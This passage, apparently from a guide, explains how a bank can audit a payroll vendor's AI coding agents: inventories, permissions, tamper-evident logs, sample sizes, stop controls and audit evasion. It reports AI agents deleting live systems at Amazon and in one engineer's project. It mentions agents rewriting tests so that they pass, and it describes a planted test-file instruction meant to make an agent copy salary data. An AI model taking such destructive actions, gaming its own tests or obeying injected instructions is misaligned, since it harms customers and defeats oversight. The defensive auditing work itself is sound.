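Customers cannot easily assign auditors at random, but they can copy the re-checks used in Gujarat. The bank could use its audit right to repeat 5 of the 25 tests in the vendor's SOC 2 report, which would take perhaps two days. This would help most if the vendor's auditor knew about it in advance, since the threat of a re-check may have influenced the auditors in Gujarat as much as the re-checks themselves. A pooled audit, in which customers choose and pay the auditors themselves, costs more but removes the conflict of interest more completely.

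### False and empty certificates

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Visitors could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had done the review.

The most prominent recent allegations concern Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Investors valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). An anonymous author whose employer was a Delve customer made the accusations in March 2026 in DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026). The author alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. According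 to the post, more than 99% of customers over six months went through the same two audit firms, which approved nearly identical reports.

The post also describes Delve cutting a $15,000 quote for SOC 2 to $6,000 after the customer mentioned a competitor. The lower price included a second certification and a 200-hour security test. Even if the whole $6,000 had paid for the test, that would be $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, a price below the plausible cost of the work is a warning sign.

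Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that its documents were templates for customers to adapt. By Delve's own account, customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. This could be innocent, because the customer is supposed to write the description of its own system, but it would be a serious fault if the draft already contained test results.

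Two weeks later its chief executive was more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers, admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standard, and offered all active customers a free second audit. He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted all automation that touched auditors' work. But he maintained that the post mixed fabricated claims with stolen data as part of a smear campaign. The start-up investor Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, The Tech reported. The changes don't prove the allegations, but removing audit firms suggests that Delve had some doubt about their earlier work.

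A bank would have encountered this problem indirectly, as the customer of a vendor that used Delve, and the vendor itself may have believed its report was sound. According to the post, Delve's software published a web page listing a Delve customer's security measures before that customer had done any of the work.

The AICPA has since tightened its checks on audit firms. Other accountants already review each firm's work periodically, and from 1 June 2026 the institute planned to contact reviewers early when a firm performs SOC 2 audits. If they see a warning sign, such as an implausibly short timetable, reviewers may compare about five of the firm's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests mean that the audits did not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights*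 (2026) also warned about auditors who have business arrangements with makers of compliance software. An audit firm that gets hundreds of clients from one software company has more reason to please that company than to please any single client.

The bank could run the same comparison itself. A bank with 800 vendors may hold 200 SOC 2 reports, and software can find those that share whole pages of test descriptions. Some overlap is normal because all the reports use the same criteria. Reports on two unrelated companies deserve a closer look if they list the same ten risks in the same order.

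### Where an assurance report is enough

If a thorough Type 2 report costs the payroll vendor €40,000 and 500 customers read it, the cost is €80 per customer, compared with about €25,000 for the bank's own one-week audit. The vendor's engineers answer the questions only once. Small customers get the same document as large ones, and nobody has to negotiate for it. For the great majority of the bank's 800 vendors, reading a recent report is a sensible amount of checking.

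For critical or important functions, an EU regulation supplementing DORA and the European Banking Authority's earlier guidelines on outsourcing let financial firms use certificates and reports, but not rely on them alone over time. The firm must be satisfied that the audit covers the systems and controls that matter to it, that the findings are current, and that the auditor tested whether the controls worked in practice. A Type 1 report by itself does not meet the last condition. The firm must also have a contractual right to ask for a wider audit scope, and must keep its right to carry out its own audits.

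These conditions do not bind the bank if it classes payroll as non-critical, but they still make a good checklist. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, notes that organisations may end up liable for a flawed report they relied on.

### Independent audits of AI developers

No report on the payroll vendor will reveal much about the AI model behind its coding agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The auditors would have access to confidential material, including the models' internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Of the four kinds of risk they would cover, unintended AI behavior and weak data protection bear directly on a payroll system. They would also examine how the companies use AI internally.

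The proposal grades audits on four levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. SOC 2 reports offer customers no comparable scale for how deeply the auditor looked.

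The proposal would help customers most by making audit findings expire. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. If the model provider replaced the model that the payroll vendor's agent runs on, the vendor would learn that the old assurance no longer applied and that it should repeat its own tests.

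The proposal goes less far on payment than the Gujarat experiment. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It recommends urgently exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on developers. It also recommends a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since 2002. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the plan, though that does not weaken the case for outside checks.

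These audits would cover only the developer's work. The payroll vendor decides which account its agent uses, whether the agent can open the salary database, and which changes it may release on its own. If the vendor downloads an open-weight model, the developer's safeguards against misuse may not come with it, so an audit of those safeguards would help the bank little. The bank could at least ask the vendor which audit its model provider has passed, at what level, and when.

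## Examining a vendor's AI agents during an audit

Suppose the payroll vendor has accepted the sample clauses and the bank sends two specialists for a week, about 80 working hours in total. Most of the work is ordinary IT auditing, such as comparing lists and following a change through the vendor's records. But an agent produces far more records than an engineer does, and some of the agent's records may carry an engineer's name.

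Two published checklists can help the auditors plan. One is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Covering them all would leave the auditors 19 minutes for each, so they have to choose. The alliance publishes separate auditing guidelines for different kinds of company, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* is the closest fit because the payroll vendor rents its coding agent. The other is the set of practices for overseeing AI agents in the FSB's June draft. The FSB wrote it for financial firms' own agents, but the bank can ask a vendor about the same practices.

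### Listing the agents

The auditors ask for the vendor's list of agents and then look for any that are missing. Under the alliance's guidelines, auditors should likewise obtain an inventory that includes agents with access to other systems and tools that generate or run code, and compare it with other records, such as permission models and architecture diagrams.

For the payroll vendor, the most useful comparisons are with software invoices, the accounts allowed to deploy code to production, and the network log. The log shows which of the vendor's computers connect to model providers, so it can reveal a free tool with no invoice. It will not show a model that runs on the vendor's own servers, but the bill for servers with AI chips might.

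If the auditors find an unlisted agent, the vendor's way of keeping track has failed and there may be others. Adding the agent to the list is not enough, and the auditors should spend longer on this step.

One entry on the list may also cover several agents. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of how to manage agents' risks, describes a planner agent that passes work to a coder agent and then to a tester agent. If the vendor's tool works this way, a log may contain "review passed" when only another agent, and no person, has checked the work. The auditors should ask for a record of each hand-off.

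### Comparing permissions with tasks

The vendor exports the permissions of the agent's account, and the auditors ask an engineer which task needs each one. The agent needs to edit the deductions code but not to read the salary database, because the vendor can test its software on invented salaries. Letting the agent release minor changes on its own saves an engineer some time, but the vendor should have to justify that permission.

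The auditors can check the engineer's answers against the logs. If the agent has not opened the salary database in six months, the vendor will struggle to show that the agent needs access. If it has opened the database 400 times, the auditors should first find out why.

The FSB extends its advice on minimum access to any sub-agents that an agent uses, but does not explain how a firm should work out the minimum. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) include an item on whether a provider's controls *can* enforce permissions specific to each agent, which a provider could satisfy without having set limits for any particular agent.

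A permissions list may omit rights that the agent's account inherits from a group, and passwords stored in files that the agent can read. The FSB recommends access controls that grant and remove agents' permissions in real time, depending on the situation. This is good security, but it makes a list printed on the day of the audit less informative, so the auditors also need the history of grants and removals.

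### Tracing changes from request to effect

The auditors then select changes and follow each one from the request, through the agent's work and the approval, to the effect on payslips. Suppose they select a change from 9 June 2026, requested to add a new rounding rule to one pension scheme. The agent's log shows that it edited three files, one of which belongs to a different scheme. The tests passed, the vendor classed the change as minor, and it went live at 14:10 without approval. The bank can check the effect by comparing its employees' deductions for May and June, because it holds every payslip the vendor has produced for it.

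The auditors should also trace some changes backwards, from the code now in use to the original requests, because this can reveal changes that nobody requested. Starting from the requests shows only whether the vendor did what its staff asked for.

The alliance's guidelines for cloud providers tell auditors to check logs and audit trails to confirm that staff "regularly" review source code, but that word doesn't specify whether one unreviewed change in ten is acceptable. The bank can instead test whether the vendor follows its own written rule, and then ask whether that rule is strict enough.

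The FSB's draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the final outcome, including what the agent took to be success. The last item matters because an agent may report success when the tests passed, even if it rewrote one of them so that it would pass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the plans the agent rejected and the influence of any information it looked up.

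Records of an agent's reasoning can suggest where to look, but auditors should not treat them as proof. The model generates this text, and it may not reflect what determined the action. The files the agent opened and the commands it ran are better evidence.

Some of these records may be outside the vendor's control. Under the *Singapore Consensus*, whoever operates the software that coordinates several agents is responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent. For the payroll agent, that operator could be the company that rents out the coding tool, and the bank has no contract with that company.

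### Agents that appear as employees

If the coding agent opens the salary database under a senior engineer's account, the database log will record the access under the engineer's name. The auditors could then blame the engineer for something the agent did, or count the agent's work as human and conclude that the vendor hardly uses AI.

Some clues can help an auditor tell an agent's edits from a person's, though none will do so correctly for every record. If an account edits 20 files in 40 seconds, a person probably didn't type the changes. The toolmaker's usage records may show which engineers ran the agent and when. Some coding tools also add their name to the description of each change, though engineers can switch this off.

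The vendor can solve most of the problem by giving the agent a separate identity, with its own account, password and permissions, and naming an employee who is responsible for it. Each record should then show both the agent and the person who started the task. The FSB's draft recommends assigning individual identifiers to agents and documenting them. For a vendor with one coding agent, this is probably less than a day's work.

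Researchers have proposed ways to link an agent more strongly to the person behind it. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which compares several such proposals, describes signed digital tokens that record what an agent has permission to do. It notes that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, so an auditor still needs a log of what the agent did next.

Giving agents separate identities doesn't always make their work traceable. Two agents may share one account, or an engineer may copy code from an agent's window and submit it personally, so the change history shows only the engineer. Auditors can ask about these practices in interviews, because the records alone may not reveal them.

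### Logs that show tampering

Someone at the vendor can edit an ordinary log, but a tamper-evident log makes later edits visible. The system computes a hash, a short code that changes if any character of the record changes, for each record and stores it in the next one. If someone alters a record from June, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

*Auditable Agents* reports that checking each action before it runs takes a few milliseconds and produces tamper-evident records as a by-product. A vendor therefore cannot easily object that keeping these records would slow its agent down.

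Someone who controls the whole log could change the June entry and recalculate every hash after it, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing this evidence on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The payroll vendor could get much the same protection by emailing the latest hash to the bank each evening. If the vendor later changed an entry made before that email, the bank could prove it.

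Missing records are a harder problem, because a hash cannot protect a record that never entered the log. An engineer might run the agent from a laptop not connected to the logging system. The auditors can look for gaps by comparing the log with a record the vendor does not control, such as the model provider's bill. If the provider charged for 9,000 requests in a month and the log contains 6,000, the vendor has to explain the difference.

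*NovaFabric* (2026) also aims to make an agent's run replayable. This would help most after a failure, when auditors want to go through one run step by step. It would not help them choose which of thousands of runs to examine.

### How many records to read

Software can check every change for a missing approval or test in a few minutes, so the auditors need a sample only for questions that take judgement, such as whether the agent had a good reason to open a particular file.

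If a share *p* of the records show an improper action, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fraction *p* of an agent's actions is improper, the chance that *n* randomly sampled records are all proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one improper action is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 action in 1,000 is improper, the auditors need about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of finding one.

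Auditors need to sample more records if the vendor's logs do not separate the agent's actions from the engineers'. Suppose the agent took 60,000 of the 300,000 actions logged last year, and 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions was improper. If the engineers did nothing wrong, only 1 in 5,000 logged actions was improper, and the auditors need to sample about 15,000 records.

| Share of agent actions that are improper | Chance that 25 agent records include one | Agent records needed for a 95% chance | Records needed if agents take one action in five and logs do not mark them |
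|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 30 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

Reading 3,000 records at three minutes each would take 150 hours, nearly twice the time the two specialists have for the whole audit. Reading 15,000 would take 750 hours. Giving the agent a separate identity therefore saves 600 hours of reading and takes less than a day of the vendor's time.

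The formula only works if auditors recognise every improper action they see. If they notice only half of them, they need to read about 6,000 records instead of 3,000. If they find nothing wrong in 3,000 records, they can be fairly confident that the rate of improper actions is below 1 in 1,000. But the agent took 60,000 actions, so dozens of them could still be improper.

Instead of starting with a random sample, auditors should usually look first at the riskiest actions, such as those that touched the salary database, changed a permission or edited a test. Suppose 2,000 actions touched the database, and 40 of the year's 60 improper actions are among them. One in 50 of those actions is then improper, so reading about 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one and takes less than eight hours. The auditors cannot know in advance where the problems are, so they should also read a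 small random sample of everything else.

Under the alliance's guidelines on sandboxing (running AI tools in isolated environments), auditors should select "a representative sample" based on risk, but the guidelines do not give a size. An auditor could read 25 records or 3,000 and claim to have followed them. The bank should agree on the sample size with the auditors beforehand and ask them to report the chance of detection next to the result.

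### Testing the stop control

The FSB's draft lists a "kill switch" among the common forms of human oversight, ranging from shutting an agent down completely to gradually returning to human operation. The vendor will probably have a written procedure for stopping its coding agent, and the auditors should watch someone carry it out.

Auditors can ask the vendor to give the agent a harmless task on a test system, then choose a moment and ask whoever is on duty to stop it. They should time how long this takes, then check whether a job is still running on a server after the tool's window is closed, whether the agent's password still works, and whether a half-finished change needs to be reversed. The test may also show that only one engineer has the authority to stop the agent, and that this engineer is away.

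Payroll should keep running when the agent is stopped. If the engineers have relied on the agent for a year, they may no longer know the deductions code well enough to fix an urgent fault without it. The auditors can test this by asking one of them to make a small correction by hand.

Stephen T, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, wanted it to add tested deactivation to its practices, quoting its observation that overriding or reversing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible." A test is better evidence than a written procedure, but it covers only the failure the auditors simulated. An agent that outsiders have manipulated may be harder to stop than one doing a harmless task.

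### Checking model and prompt versions

Auditors need to know which model and system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before every task) the agent used on each date. Under the alliance's guidelines for AI customers, auditors should verify that a company documents which model versions are in live use. For checks on prompts, the guidelines suggest a repository of system prompts and a log of the prompts the system processed over a set period.

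The auditors compare these dates with the vendor's test records to see whether the vendor repeated its payroll tests after each change of model. They should check prompt changes in the same way. An engineer who deletes the line "do not edit the tax tables" has changed the agent's behaviour as much as many code changes would, but the vendor may not require anyone to review the edit.

The settings page of a vendor's AI tool usually shows the model in use today, which may not be the one that ran during the period under audit. Even a dated record of model names won't show an update that kept the same name.

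### Interviewing the engineers

The interviews come last so that the auditors can ask about particular records. They should speak to engineers one at a time, without a manager in the room if the vendor agrees. Asking an engineer to open the last change they approved and show what they looked at is more useful than asking "Do you review the agent's work?", which will almost always get a yes. The auditors can also ask how the engineers decide that a change is minor, when someone last stopped the agent, and which AI tools they use that the vendor does not pay for.

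The FSB's draft suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modifying them, which it calls rubber-stamping. It does not give a rate at which approval becomes suspicious, and no single rate would work, because an engineer who approved all 140 of an agent's changes may have a good agent. But if the typical change had 200 lines and the engineer approved it in 40 seconds, the engineer did not read it carefully.

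With the consent of the vendor's managers, auditors can get a clearer answer by adding a faulty change to the queue on a test system and seeing whether the reviewer notices. The managers should promise in advance not to punish anyone who misses it, because engineers who expect punishment will be less candid in the interviews. Engineers will probably read more carefully than usual when they know auditors are present, so missing the fault is stronger evidence of poor review than catching it is of good review.

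### Evidence for the four questions

| Question | Best records | How the auditors could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor use an agent? | Account list, invoices, network log | The agent runs under an employee's account or on the vendor's own servers |
| What can it touch? | Permissions and their history | The list leaves out inherited rights and stored passwords |
| What did it do? | Agent log, code history, database log | Records are missing or carry an engineer's name |
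| What part did it play in a failure? | Traced change, model and prompt versions, test results, interviews | The agent acted shortly before the failure but did not cause it, or engineers remember events in their own favour |

The last question is the hardest because the records show only a sequence of events, and the auditors have to infer the cause. To show that an agent's change produced a wrong deduction, the vendor can run the payroll for the same month with and without the change and compare the results. This works for a calculation but less well for an outage with several contributing faults, such as those at Amazon.

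### How much access the auditors need

Vendors can offer an auditor anything from a folder of documents to the inside of the model.

| Access | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The vendor's rules | Staff may not follow them |
| Live demonstration | That the agent can work as described | The vendor chooses the task |
| Test account | How the agent handles the auditors' own tasks | The test copy may have different permissions |
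| Logs | What the agent did in live use | Records may be missing or mislabelled |
| Model internals | How the model arrives at its outputs | Needs the model provider's consent and rare skills |

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors cannot examine an AI system rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. It argues that they should also have access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, documentation and internal test results.

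Their argument concerns audits of AI systems themselves, while a customer wants to know what a vendor's agent did to its service. For a customer, the most valuable part of the 2024 proposal is the information about deployment. More recent work on agents, such as *Auditable Agents* and the *Singapore Consensus*, deals mostly with recording actions so someone can reconstruct them later, which is closer to what the bank needs.

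A test account is worth requesting even when the auditors have logs, because logs cover only situations that have already occurred. The auditors can put a comment in a test file telling the agent to copy salary data to another folder and see whether it does. The FSB's draft recommends this kind of adversarial testing for firms' own agents. The vendor must confirm that the test copy has the same permissions, model and prompt as the live agent, or the result will not apply to the live agent.

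If the bank can get only one kind of access, it should choose logs. The vendor may object that the logs contain trade secrets or other customers' data, and supervised viewing on the vendor's screens partly addresses that objection. A demonstration is the easiest kind of access to get and the least informative, because a vendor will not demonstrate a task that its agent does badly.

### Preparing for an audit and evading it

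Much of a vendor's preparation for an audit is welcome. If an engineer compiling the permissions list finds that the agent can read every salary and removes that access, the service has improved before the auditors arrive. But 15 working days' notice also gives a vendor time to pause an agent, move its work to an engineer's account, or have staff approve every minor change it makes until the auditors leave.

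More auditing can lead a supplier to put more effort into passing the audit by hiding information and to take less care to prevent harm. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2016) shows this in a model developed with factory fires and toxic spills in mind. It happens under what the paper calls a "backfiring condition". Under the same condition, publishing negative audit reports or lending the supplier money also backfires.

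A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Controlling the agent carefully costs the vendor €12,000 a year and lowers the chance of a serious fault from 50% to 20%. A fault costs the vendor €30,000 to repair, plus €200,000 in lost business if an audit finds it. For €10,000 a year, the vendor can tidy its records so well that an audit misses 95% of faults. The vendor's expected yearly cost then depends on how likely an audit is.

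| What the vendor does | Chance of a fault | Cost if the chance of an audit is 10% | Cost if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | €25,000 | €65,000 |
| Controls the agent | 20% | €22,000 | €38,000 |
| Hides faults | 50% | €25,500 | €27,500 |
| Both | 20% | €28,200 | €29,000 |

When the chance of an audit is 10%, the vendor's cheapest option is careful control. When the bank raises that chance to 50%, hiding faults becomes cheapest, and the vendor stops paying for control because the auditors would seldom find the faults. More frequent auditing therefore raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 50%.

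In the example, at the higher audit rate, control becomes worthwhile again once the audit misses fewer than 90% of hidden faults, although the vendor may still tidy its records too. The bank would therefore gain more from making evidence harder to hide than from sending auditors more often. Real vendors are not this calculating, and a vendor that values its reputation may never consider hiding anything.

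Auditors can guard against a vendor changing its practices for the audit at no extra expense. They can choose the records themselves, take most of them from before the bank gave notice, and compare the periods before and after. If engineers approved 5% of minor changes in the month before the notice and all of them in the three weeks after it, the auditors have learned how the vendor normally works. Hiding evidence in software often leaves such traces, because a good log records changes to settings.

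Unannounced checks help most with things a vendor can change in minutes, such as permissions, accounts and approval rules. The bank might ask for a half-hour video call four times a year, on two hours' notice, in which an engineer shares the screen and opens the agent's settings. The call takes little of the vendor's time and avoids the security worries of an on-site visit. It is less useful for interviews, since the right person may be away, or for past events, which the logs cover better. The sample clauses don't include these calls, so the bank would have to negotiate them separately.

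*Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility* (Kraft, Valdés and Zheng) notes that an audit report gives only a snapshot of a supplier's current practices. With continuous access to logs, the bank would instead receive the payroll vendor's short record of each change as it happened. To hide something, the vendor would have to falsify its records every day, before it knew which ones the bank would examine.

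Software could monitor the feed for the bank and raise an alert when a change to the deductions code goes live without approval, a new account appears, or the model changes. However, the vendor still decides what to send, so the bank should compare the feed with its own payslips and with the evening hash. It must also act on the alerts, because if it ignored a warning in March, it would find it harder to put all the blame on the vendor in June. A small bank that does not want this responsibility alone could join other customers in paying one specialist to watch the feed for all of them.

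## Why vendors hold back the cause of a failure

Auditors can reconstruct a failure from a vendor's logs, but customers nearly always hear the vendor's explanation first and often hear no other. Amazon's explanations of several outages between December 2025 and March 2026 are unusually well documented because its employees gave reporters a different account.

### The December outage at Amazon Web Services

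In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in one of its two mainland China regions lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their cloud spending. The Financial Times published an explanation in February 2026, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup the service ran on.

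Employees also described a second incident, which involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. According to the newspaper, the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and in both cases the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error" and a "misconfigured role" (a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can use). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes some of the comments Amazon made to reporters.

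| | Employees, as the Financial Times reported | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by AI | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | The involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent work without intervention | An engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Checks | Nobody had to give a second approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; peer review is now mandatory for access to live systems |
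| Effect | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one region, and no customer enquiries |
| Second incident | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer | Did not affect AWS |

The two accounts differ less than the tone of Amazon's statement suggests. Both include an AI tool and an engineer with too much access, and Amazon's decision to add peer review implies that the earlier checks were too weak. The dispute is mostly about which of these facts to call the cause.

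Amazon's denial of the second incident is also narrower than it sounds. The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A customer who read only the statement could easily conclude there had been no second event.

### What AWS told its customers

AWS confirmed the December outage to Reuters on 20 February 2026, about nine weeks after it happened and only after the newspaper had reported it. Affected customers may have seen a notice on the AWS status page, which keeps a year of service history, but neither Amazon nor the reporters mention one. AWS staff had already written an internal review of the failure.

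AWS promises to publish a summary of an outage, including the contributing factors, only if the outage has "broad and significant customer impact". It published 18 of these summaries between 2011 and July 2026. One covers the October 2025 outage, which disrupted Snapchat and Venmo and which AWS traced to a bug in automation software, but none covers December 2025.

Leaving out Cost Explorer fits the rule, since few customers urgently need to see their cloud spending. But a small failure can reveal a weakness that matters elsewhere. If AI agents at AWS were working with their operators' full permissions and without a second approval, a bank that runs its payments on AWS would want to know whether agents work the same way on the services it uses.

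Amazon's point that no customer enquired is weak evidence that nobody was affected, because people who find a cost report unavailable may just try again the next day. A €9 error in a payslip would probably produce few enquiries too.

Even the February statement omits the fact customers would most want, whether Kiro made the change. Its title refers to Kiro, but the text says only that the same problem could occur with any developer tool, "AI powered or not". Customers had to learn from press reports that Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved.

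Public databases do not settle the matter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both accounts and marks its date, 15 December, as approximate. But its automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause, and the entry lists Cost Explorer, the service that failed, among the AI systems involved. A bank searching such a database for its vendors would find useful leads but should not rely on the labels.

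### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). That was probably accurate, but it would also describe many other outages, whether or not an AI agent was involved.

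An internal briefing note for a meeting of engineers on 10 March was more specific, according to a Financial Times report that Ars Technica carried as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or people, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

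Before the meeting, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Roytburg reported that the Financial Times saw both versions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, adds that CNBC also viewed the documents and reported the deletion.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It denied requiring new approvals for AI-assisted changes and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. But CNBC reported a plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the website.

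The deletion may have been a legitimate correction by a colleague who knew that the note's author had overestimated the role of AI. Someone may instead have removed an accurate but embarrassing line. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but an auditor with access to the document's history and its editors probably could. Customers should therefore ask for drafts of a failure review as well as the final version, although vendors will resist.

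Roytburg quotes Amazon's reply as referring to advice from "an agent", but the text on Amazon's website refers to "an AI tool". Amazon may have revised the post, or the quotation may be inexact. The difference could determine whether a contract clause about AI agents applies.

### How "user error" and "the agent did it" can both be true

At least three things had to go wrong for the December outage to happen. An engineer had too much access, the agent chose a destructive way to fix a problem, and nobody had to approve the change. If any one of these had been different, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up. Each is therefore a cause, and a company that names only one is choosing which of the real causes to report.

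A smaller case that Nolan describes shows this more clearly, because the person responsible had no reason to hide anything. Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. His mistake in setting up a new laptop left the automation unable to tell the live system from copies that were safe to delete, and the agent erased the live one, including years of course data. By his own account, he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

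Amazon is right that any tool or manual action could cause the same problem, but a customer also needs to know how often each one does. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but might well have hesitated before deleting a live system. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Nolan cites a December 2025 report by CodeRabbit that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, across 470 proposed changes to open-source software. CodeRabbit sells code reviews, and models have improved since then, so the figure is weak evidence of how often today's agents delete live systems. Amazon has much better data on its own incidents but has not published them.

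For the customers who lost Cost Explorer, it hardly matters whether the engineer or the agent was at fault, because both worked for Amazon and the company was responsible either way. It matters much more to companies that are considering buying Kiro, which Amazon sells by subscription. Amazon is also pushing its own developers to adopt Kiro and has set a target for 80% of them to use AI coding tools every week, according to Engadget. Buyers who hear that "the agent deleted a live system" may ask whether it could happen again, whereas "user error" suggests that they will be safe if they are careful. GeekWire made a similar point about why the story was so unwelcome. Amazon's explanation could still be true, but the company has a commercial reason to prefer it.

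The payroll vendor has different incentives because it rents its agent. It could blame the toolmaker, but its customers would then ask why it let the agent release changes without approval, so it would probably prefer to call the cause "a software change".

### When disclosing the cause pays

A simple model shows when a vendor that cares only about money would disclose. Suppose the payroll vendor's agent has caused a serious error. The vendor has to correct the payslips, but it can keep the agent's part to itself. Disclosing it would cost *D*, in claims, extra audits and lost renewals. If the vendor hides it, customers find out with probability *q*, and the vendor then pays *D* plus an extra penalty *P* for the concealment. The expected cost of hiding is *q*(*D* + *P*), so the vendor discloses when

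*D* < *q*(*D* + *P*), which is the same as *q* > *D* / (*D* + *P*).

If *D* is €2 million and *P* is €6 million, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. A vendor that thinks it has a 10% chance of being found out will keep quiet, since hiding the cause costs it €800,000 on average, which is less than *D*.

Audits encourage disclosure by raising *q*, the chance of discovery. If that chance is 10% without an audit, and an audit would independently find the agent's part in the failure 20% of the time, the combined chance is 28%, just enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Penalties and leniency don't change the chance of discovery, but they lower the threshold at which disclosure becomes cheaper.

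| | Cost of disclosing | Cost if found out | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €2 million | €8 million | 25% |
| Extra penalty rises to €10 million | €2 million | €12 million | 17% |
| Leniency halves the cost of early disclosure | €1 million | €8 million | 12.5% |
| Both | €1 million | €12 million | 8% |

The leniency must apply only to early disclosure. If a vendor caught hiding the cause got the same discount, the cost of being caught would fall to €7 million and the threshold would be about 14%.

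A fixed penalty encourages vendors to disclose small failures more than large ones, although customers most need to know about the large ones. If *D* rises to €6 million while *P* stays the same, the threshold doubles to 50%. If the penalty grew with the damage, so that *P* was always three times *D*, the threshold would stay at 25%.

A €6 million penalty would require about 16 customers like the bank to leave, since each renewal brings the vendor about €387,500 in profit. Most of the threat therefore comes from other customers hearing about the concealment, which depends on whether the audited customer is allowed to tell them.

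The model also assumes that a vendor either discloses the cause or hides it, but a vendor can give a true but vague answer. If the payroll vendor reports "a software change" and the bank later learns about the agent, the vendor can reply that it never lied. The extra penalty might then be only €500,000, which would raise the threshold to 80%. If the contract specifically requires the vendor to disclose whether an AI agent was involved, the vague answer is a breach and the larger penalty applies again.

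The model also omits leaks, which brought both Amazon cases to light. If each person who knows the cause has a 2% chance of telling a reporter or a customer, the chance that at least one of 15 people talks is 26%, already over the starting threshold. At a small payroll company where three engineers know, it is 6%. Large vendors may therefore be less able to keep a cause secret than small ones, even though customers put more effort into auditing the large ones.

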